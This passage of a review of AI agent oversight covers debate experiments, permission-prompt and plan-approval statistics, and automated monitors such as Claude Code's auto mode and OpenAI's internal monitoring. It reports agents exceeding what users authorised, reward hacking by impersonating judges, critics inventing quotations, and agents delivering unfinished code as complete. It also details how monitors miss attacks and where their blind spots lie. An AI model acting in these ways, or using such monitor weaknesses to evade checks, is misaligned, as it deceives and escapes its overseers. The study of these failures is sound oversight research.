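An approver can usually open the same files as the agent, so it matters more whether debate helps a judge who can see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate again beat consultancy. But when weaker judges had all the information, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Where the debate setup hid an article from the judge, letting the judge read it worked better than a debate about it.

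These results suggest that debate helped in the story experiments largely by showing the judge evidence. If so, a permission prompt that displays the relevant records might provide much of the same benefit with fewer resources, as the fuller prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it preferred. The judge was about as likely to believe the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected more of the adviser's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

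*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when an opponent helps a judge who can see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct, again a checkable fact. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by lowering the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

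In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique did as well as a longer exchange.

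A good critique of a program can be an input that makes the code fail. Many participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed silent defects because they did not think of such an input. If a critic supplied one, the reviewer would not have to predict where the error was and could run the code to check whether the critic was right. There is no equivalent test for the claim that a plan will upset a customer next month.

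Other results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two debaters work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3% worse.

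### Training models to win

These experiments only prompted models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models this way on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater.) A weaker model, without the answer key, judged whether the final answer was correct.

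When the model had no opponent, it learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the model did not develop this behaviour, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small difference between the peaks, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

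The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem. Even with the normal judge, it stopped acknowledging that correct solutions were correct, despite instructions to acknowledge them. An approver with a critic like this would face an objection to nearly every action, and would soon have reason to ignore the objections.

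### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also assumes that an honest model can point to the flaw in a bad argument. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how this can fail. Suppose a dishonest model claims that a very large number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, so a factor must exist. But finding the factor could take any computer too long, so the opponent cannot say which range contains it. This is an obfuscated argument, in which both models can detect that there is an error but neither can locate it.

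An agent's plan could have the same structure. A critic may know that such plans usually fail but not know which of this plan's hundreds of small assumptions is wrong. If the rules require the critic to name the wrong assumption, it will probably lose the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, says how likely its parts are to be true:

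1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover earns more the further off the estimate was, provided that it named the right direction. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

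Suppose an argument has ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can rate the whole argument as wrong and each part as 90% likely to be true without contradicting itself. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more parts in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding it.

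Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can avoid losing to any dishonest prover, using somewhat more computation than the prover. The computation grows exponentially with the number of parts each claim is split into, so that number has to be small. The proof also assumes that the person judges correctly in the last round.

An honest prover needs more than this to win. It must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

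P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning this majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4.

Long plans are less stable because one failed step can ruin the whole plan. If a plan divides into two halves that must both succeed, ρ is 2 for that split. A plan of 64 essential steps takes six such splits to get down to a single step. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of splits, so the guarantee here is 1/128. A reward that small could be hard to learn from, and the guarantee halves each time the plan doubles in length.

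If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even when it is true. This default is cautious, like that of approval in advance, and could block many good plans. The result is a theorem, not an experimental finding. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

### From single facts to long plans

Approving a long plan differs from these experiments because it requires forecasting and because the debaters may lack the decisive fact. In the story experiments, both debaters had read the whole story, so one of them could always have found the decisive passage. Two models arguing over an agent's plan may both be unaware that a colleague is using a branch, especially if they are copies of the same model. Their debate would then miss the problem, and the judge might approve the plan with more confidence than before the debate.

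Most of the judges also knew that exactly one of two answers was right, whereas a plan may have several flaws or none, and harmful plans are rare. Suppose a judge was right about 88% of both harmful and harmless actions, matching the best result with human judges. If 20 of 1,000 actions were harmful, the judge would stop about 18 of them, along with about 118 harmless ones.

Debates also take time. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 11 minutes, so judging one debate for each of 50 actions would take more than nine hours. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts, which would save most of that time but would also copy the judge's mistakes.

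When debaters argue about forecasts, a dishonest one can also describe a future in which every step is plausible but the whole sequence is very unlikely. Ten independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening will all happen less than 3% of the time. Irving and colleagues could not find a natural way to handle this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later extended the theory to systems that involve chance, but its method requires a debater to write out the full argument for a claim, which for a long plan could be more than anyone would read.

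Researchers could test debate on plans directly by having models argue before a judge over what an agent proposes to do in a copy of a real system. After the verdict, they would run every plan, including the rejected ones, and record any damage. One comparison group of judges would see only the plan, and another would see the records the debaters quoted but not their arguments. A third would see only the results, and comparing its verdicts with those of the debate judges would show whether arguments can make up for not knowing the outcome.

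## Usage records and interviews from deployed agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew which answers or actions were wrong. Companies that run AI agents, by contrast, can count millions of decisions that people made about their own work, but they rarely know which of the agent's actions were harmful. Most of the published records come from Anthropic and cover one product, Claude Code, which people use mainly for programming.

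### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click yes by reflex.

That may be true, but the approval rate alone cannot show it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, as in the cost model, and two users each refuse 30 prompts. One refuses all 20 harmful commands and 10 harmless ones, while the other refuses 30 harmless commands and approves every harmful one. Both users have a 97% approval rate. The hypothetical approver in the cost model caught 60% of the harmful actions while approving almost 94% of all actions, close to the real figure from March.

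A company can calculate a rejection rate by counting clicks, but a detection rate also requires establishing which commands were harmful. Anthropic did this in its experiment with 1,053 testers, so that experiment is much better evidence of poor detection than the 97% figure.

The share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half between the two reports. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, so the samples may also have differed.

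Many actions never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches permission prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, such as permission to run one formatting tool. But Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Users who approve everything have good reason to switch the prompts off, and once they do, they no longer count towards the approval rate. The 97% approval rate therefore probably understates how much users let the agent do unchecked.

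### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more often. This is plausible, since a plan may come up once in a task and permission prompts dozens of times, so users have less chance to tire of reviewing plans.

However, a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, whether it appears in a prompt or in a plan. If the objections are independent, a 16-step plan has a 39% chance of containing at least one step the user objects to. The gap could therefore arise even if users paid no more attention to plans than to prompts.

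Someone who rejects a plan may only want to add a requirement, whereas someone who refuses a shell command usually wants to stop it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*, most of whom refined a single plan by chatting with the agent. They often skipped planning for small changes and asked for plans when a feature was large, a system was unfamiliar or a component was sensitive. A first draft is more likely to need changes for such work.

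Users may also have stronger opinions about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. Someone who has decided what to build can tell whether a plan matches that decision, but may not care which command the agent uses to search a folder.

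An AI model read the transcripts and attributed each of these decisions to the user or the agent. It may have attributed too many of them to users, because people can adopt an agent's preference as their own. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 86% of professional analysts' choices matched the option the agent had been assigned to favour.

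HULA, another coding system, requires engineers to approve a plan of changes to particular files before it writes any code. According to Felder and colleagues, engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated, so they rejected about 18%, compared with 39% for Claude Code. HULA requires a plan for every job, including easy ones, while Claude Code users can choose when to ask for one. HULA's plans may also contain fewer details to dispute. The lower rejection rate is therefore not a sign that HULA's engineers were less careful, and neither figure measures how many of the approved plans were wrong.

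Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the code line by line, so approving the plan partly meant relying on a veto afterwards.

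This can be a sensible way to divide one's attention, but it sometimes creates more work later. One participant said that reading a skipped section of a plan would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said the agent's constant requests for confirmation had led to a habit of answering "yes, yes, yes" without questioning the plan. Reading more carefully would not always have helped. In one case, the agent's plan was impossible because of a network restriction mentioned only deep in another team's documentation.

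Felder and colleagues then built a tool that divides a plan into parts, including the agent's assumptions, and lets the developer comment on each one. They compared it with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a study of 16 developers. With the tool, more of the developers' interventions were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. The developers felt more in control but spent longer reviewing plans. These measures do not show whether the developers caught more errors.

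### Do experienced users move from approval to intervention?

Users can also stop an agent while it is working. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), both interruptions and automatic approval became more common as users gained experience with Claude Code:

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
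| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The rate of automatic approval rose above 40% by a user's 750th session.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, people move away from approval in advance as they learn to use an agent. Interrupting prevents further actions but doesn't reverse those already taken, so it is not quite a veto afterwards.

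The figures are consistent with this interpretation but do not prove it. They are averages over many people, so the users who switched off approval may not be the ones who interrupted more. Comparing the same users' interruptions before and after they switched approval off would be more informative. The most experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped using it long before then.

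Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may have approved each action because they had not changed the settings.

People interrupt agents for several reasons besides correcting errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to correct it or add context in only about 3% of turns. This figure does not measure how often they caught errors, because some of those interruptions would have supplied information that the user forgot to mention.

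Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop does not necessarily mean that people had stopped paying attention, since even a vigilant overseer has fewer reasons to intervene when the agent is more reliable.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval for an action. The off-switch game predicts that an agent uncertain about what people want should defer to them in this way. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

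Oversight of harder tasks may be less close in other products. Anthropic also found signs of human involvement in agents that its customers had built on its models, in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be giving up close supervision on tasks where an early error has more time to spread.

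Watching also becomes harder when someone runs several agents, because a person can answer their questions in turn but can hardly follow them all live. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

Some organisations may be becoming more cautious about removing approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they allowed certain changes to live systems on the basis of automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The fall may partly reflect who answered each survey, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

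### What developers say they do

Interviews can reveal work that leaves no trace in a company's records, such as reading the finished code in another program. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from their own company. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits before a task, for example by listing commands that the agent may never run;
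- planning the task with the agent and dividing it into small parts;
- watching the agent as it works;
- reviewing the result.

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions. Still, the developers put most of their effort in before and after the run. They rarely watched the agent live, and most never chose to read its reasoning as it worked.

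This seems to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents, though a user who interrupts 9% of turns may not have been watching the rest. The developers often relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This could also explain why many Claude Code users interrupt an agent that seems slow or stuck. The developers had also given their agents fairly small tasks, which left little time to intervene. Some found that correcting an agent midway didn't work well, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

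The developers reviewed results more closely when more was at stake, which is consistent with the cost model. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let the agent work freely on prototypes.

Even careful reviewers found the work difficult. Several said that agents produced a lot of code, which the reviewers understood less well than code they had written themselves. One spent a long time trying to adjust a font size. When asked to fix something, an agent might also change other parts of the program, so the reviewer had to check everything again. A veto can therefore require several reviews of the same job, and the cost model's 50 cents per result did not include the repeat reviews.

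The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Many checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. This is risky. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which coding agents frequently departed from the plans they had been given. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the defects that the automatic checks did not detect. One developer gave two agents the same request and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents do not make the same mistakes.

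Review after the fact may become less careful with repetition, just as approval in advance does. Felder and colleagues cite longitudinal research which found that repeated exposure to agents' pull requests was associated with more approvals and fewer comments on the code. The agents may have improved over the same period, so this does not prove that the reviewers became less careful.

### What OpenClaw users wanted to control

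The developers in these interviews were professionals at well-resourced companies. OpenClaw has a broader audience. It is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own experience with OpenClaw. An AI model identified what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent this concerned and whether the writer's wishes had been met.

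The people who wrote the posts cared especially about the conditions they set for a run, such as what it could cost, which files and accounts the agent could reach, what it recorded and when it had to ask. They had usually got what they wanted when they described what the agent delivered, but usually had not when they described supervising it. This is consistent with a preference for control before or after a run over interruption during it, similar to the one the developers showed in practice. However, the posts don't test this directly, because nobody asked the writers to choose between these kinds of control.

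The users did not seem to object to checkpoints, meaning approval requests and other points where they could intervene. Among posts about checkpoints, 67.7% described wishes that had been met, compared with 54.6% of all posts. But fewer than 3% of posts were mainly about checkpoints, while 13% were about what a run consumed and cost. The effort of watching and checking the agent seems to have bothered people more than having a chance to intervene.

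Some users gave the agent more access over time. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Others had learned to check its work because it could fail without warning. One wrote that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", meaning that they delivered unfinished code as if it were complete. A spending limit set in advance can limit the loss from a mistake with the debit card without the owner watching each purchase, but it would not reveal the unfinished code.

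People who post on Reddit may have stronger opinions than other users, and one person can write many posts. Ma and colleagues also had to rely on what people chose to mention, which leaves out any errors that users never noticed.

### The 0.8% of actions that cannot be undone

If people increasingly let agents act first, it matters how many of the agents' actions can be reversed. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

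This figure counts actions, while reversibility in the cost model (*r*) is a share of the harm, so the figure doesn't show that vetoes would almost always work. Suppose that errors are equally common in reversible and irreversible actions, but that an error in an irreversible action does 100 times as much harm. The irreversible 0.8% of actions would then account for about 45% of the harm, which a later veto could not undo.

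The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, because Anthropic selected individual actions rather than whole jobs. An agent that edits a file 200 times counts far more than one that makes a single bank transfer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. The proportion of irreversible actions could be much higher in other work, such as sales or customer service.

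Claude had to judge each action without seeing the whole sequence it belonged to. For example, an edit to a price list is easy to reverse until another action sends the list to customers. Anthropic also could not always tell whether an action was real, and believes many of the riskiest were tests. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data to check. The 0.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how often agents take actions that look irreversible when judged individually, not of how often their mistakes have permanent effects.

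### How ratings change after people act on advice

Usage records can also show whether people judge an AI system's help differently after acting on it. Anthropic studied this in chatbot conversations, where the user, not the system, takes the action. It searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of what it calls disempowerment, in which the chatbot leaves people with less accurate beliefs, shifts their value judgements away from what they really think, or leads them to act against their own values. For example, it might draft a confrontational message that someone sends to their partner unchanged and later regrets.

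About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed potential for severely distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 showed potential for severely distorted actions.

Anthropic examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. But the share fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or on scripts from Claude. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition".

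This resembles the RLHS result, in which customers became less satisfied with a dishonest chatbot after they learned what they had bought. Anthropic's evidence comes from real decisions, but it is weaker in other ways. It compares different conversations rather than following the same people before and after they acted. Users may be more likely to return to complain about a message to a partner that went badly than to report one that went well. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't.

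Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them were an important exception, as they continued to rate the conversations favourably. Some had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the beliefs and did not express regret. Someone who regrets sending a message can recognise the advice as bad once the reply arrives, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may interpret the consequences as further proof of it and so rate the chatbot favourably again.

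## Automated monitors that block first or flag later

Users who tire of permission prompts often switch them off, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer coding agents in which a model reviews risky actions in place of the user. A model monitor can block an action before it runs or flag it afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode mostly blocks first, while OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents mostly flags later.

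### How auto mode decides what to block

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers and checks only the third. The first tier contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a formatting tool. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check. The second tier contains edits inside the project folder. The third contains everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

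The check is itself a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of March 2026, and it works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning delays only a few.

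The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the model to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. Khan and colleagues found a similar danger in their debate experiments, where judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. The results of earlier actions include web pages and files, which may contain an attacker's instructions, and leaving them out prevents the model from following those instructions.

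Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and results made the check worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

In the branch example, the check would receive the request to "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent had looked up, so it could not determine who was using them. It would still block the command, because the request did not clearly cover branches on the shared server. Auto mode therefore avoids some of the forecasting that makes approval difficult. The check depends on whether the user authorised a dangerous action, which is often easier to judge than whether a colleague will need a deleted branch.

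Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the check should never approve, even if the user explicitly requests them. The category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block, so after a mistaken block it usually needs only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, the program stops. Users may read these requests more carefully than ordinary permission prompts because the requests are rarer and each follows several blocks.

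### Mistaking related consent for permission

Anthropic measured the check's errors on 10,000 actions that its employees' agents had taken in ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

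The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If 20 of 1,000 actions were harmful, as in the cost model, the first stage alone would stop about 19 of them and 83 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 17 harmful actions and 4 harmless ones. In the cost model, a missed harmful action costs $500 and stopping a harmless one costs $10, so the second stage is worth using only if fewer than about 15 in 1,000 actions are harmful. Harmful actions are probably rarer than that in ordinary coding, which favours using both stages.

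The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The sample therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and the check might also be more likely to miss them. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the check did better, catching 89% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous.

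In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the history of a branch on the server and can erase other people's work. The user had not mentioned replacing the history. The check also sometimes treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission for the new one.

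Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A human approver has an advantage here because the person who wrote "clean up the PR" knows what they meant, but this helps only if they read the approval prompt. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

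More information can also improve the check. It now receives a repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes, and it checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Anthropic made these additions after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the revised check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also improved when their prompts contained more facts.

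These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is little evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks. There was clearer evidence for automatic review in the same test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when Codex reviewed its actions automatically.

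### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change in the local workspace and 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

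Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison does not show that auto mode made serious harm less common. Suppose that in every 100,000 sessions of each kind, 24 caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though it was equally common in both modes. This could happen if the systems often flagged auto mode sessions in which the check had blocked a dangerous attempt and no harm followed. Anthropic did not publish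 how many sessions of each kind there were, or how many its systems flagged.

People also choose when to use each mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for routine work but checks each action by hand when the agent has access to live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, whichever mode is better at preventing it. A fairer test would randomly assign similar jobs to the two modes and count the harm in every session.

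The comparison does show that manual approval let serious harm through in real work as well as in an experiment with nothing at stake.

### How OpenAI monitors its internal agents

OpenAI uses coding agents in its own research and engineering. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company first monitored these agents by reviewing each session after it had ended. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checked the agent's tool use and reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review cannot stop anything in the session itself, but it can start a repair or prevent the same behaviour from happening again.

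By October, part of the monitoring took place while the model was still working. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the aim is to let responders intervene before incidents escalate. It lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- activation probes, which are classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity;
- a model that acts as a reviewer;
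- an investigative agent;
- an automated investigation.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* explains that the classifiers inspect this activity at every token (the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step). When the classifiers find an anomaly, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Like auto mode's two stages, this arrangement runs a quick check on everything and saves the more compute-intensive analysis for the few cases that look suspicious.

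A high-priority alert immediately pages security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The alert therefore changes the default from continuing unless someone objects, as under a veto, to pausing at the deadline unless staff have evidence that nothing is wrong.

For models at or above the capability tier OpenAI calls Sol, the company requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

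In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tested the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Delay, context and false alarms

A blocking monitor delays every action it reviews, although a model usually answers much sooner than a person would. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. The figure comes from Anthropic and measures convenience, not safety. A monitor that flags later doesn't delay the agent's actions, so a developer can have it read more of the record and reason for longer.

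A monitor that reviews actions afterwards also has more to read. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a monitor that reads the whole run can connect the message to the auditor with the earlier step that copied raw invoice data into the attachment. It can also read what happened after the agent sent the file. Auto mode's check may receive the earlier copying command, but never the results of the agent's actions.

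The two companies also disagree about whether a monitor should read the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's monitor reads it and can find a bad intention behind an ordinary-looking action. Auto mode's check doesn't read it, so it can miss such an intention, but the agent's reasoning also can't influence its decision. Anthropic considers the approaches complementary. Checking actions may catch an agent that hides its intention but attempts something that breaks a rule, and reading the reasoning may reveal the purpose of an agent whose actions look harmless.

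False alarms cause less trouble when a monitor blocks, because the agent usually just tries something else. When a monitor flags, someone may have to investigate. If a company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of them, staff would receive 400 false alarms a day. Only a large team could investigate each one properly within a 30-minute deadline, which is a good reason for OpenAI to put several automated layers before the human response. A mistaken pause can also be expensive if it stops a long training run.

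Like rejected prompts, blocked actions are a poor measure of how many errors an overseer catches. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, and Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the check is useful. But if the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and the errors were independent, a session with 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of a false alarm. The figure could therefore reflect useful blocks, false alarms or a mixture.

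Blocking's greatest advantage is that nobody has to respond in time. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If a monitor had raised the alarm afterwards, staff might have saved some of the jobs, but only by responding before the deletions finished. An agent taking one action a minute could take 30 more before OpenAI's deadline.

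An alarm after thirty minutes may be soon enough when harm builds up gradually, as when an agent fills a shared disk, but it is too late when an agent publishes a password, which someone may copy within seconds. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A late alarm about repairable harm is useful only if people also have a working way to restore the damaged system.

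Developers can use both approaches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists both blocking safeguards and monitoring among its protections. Developers could reasonably block actions that could do immediate, permanent harm and use later monitoring to find patterns that show up only over many steps.

### Refusing an edit that software cannot verify

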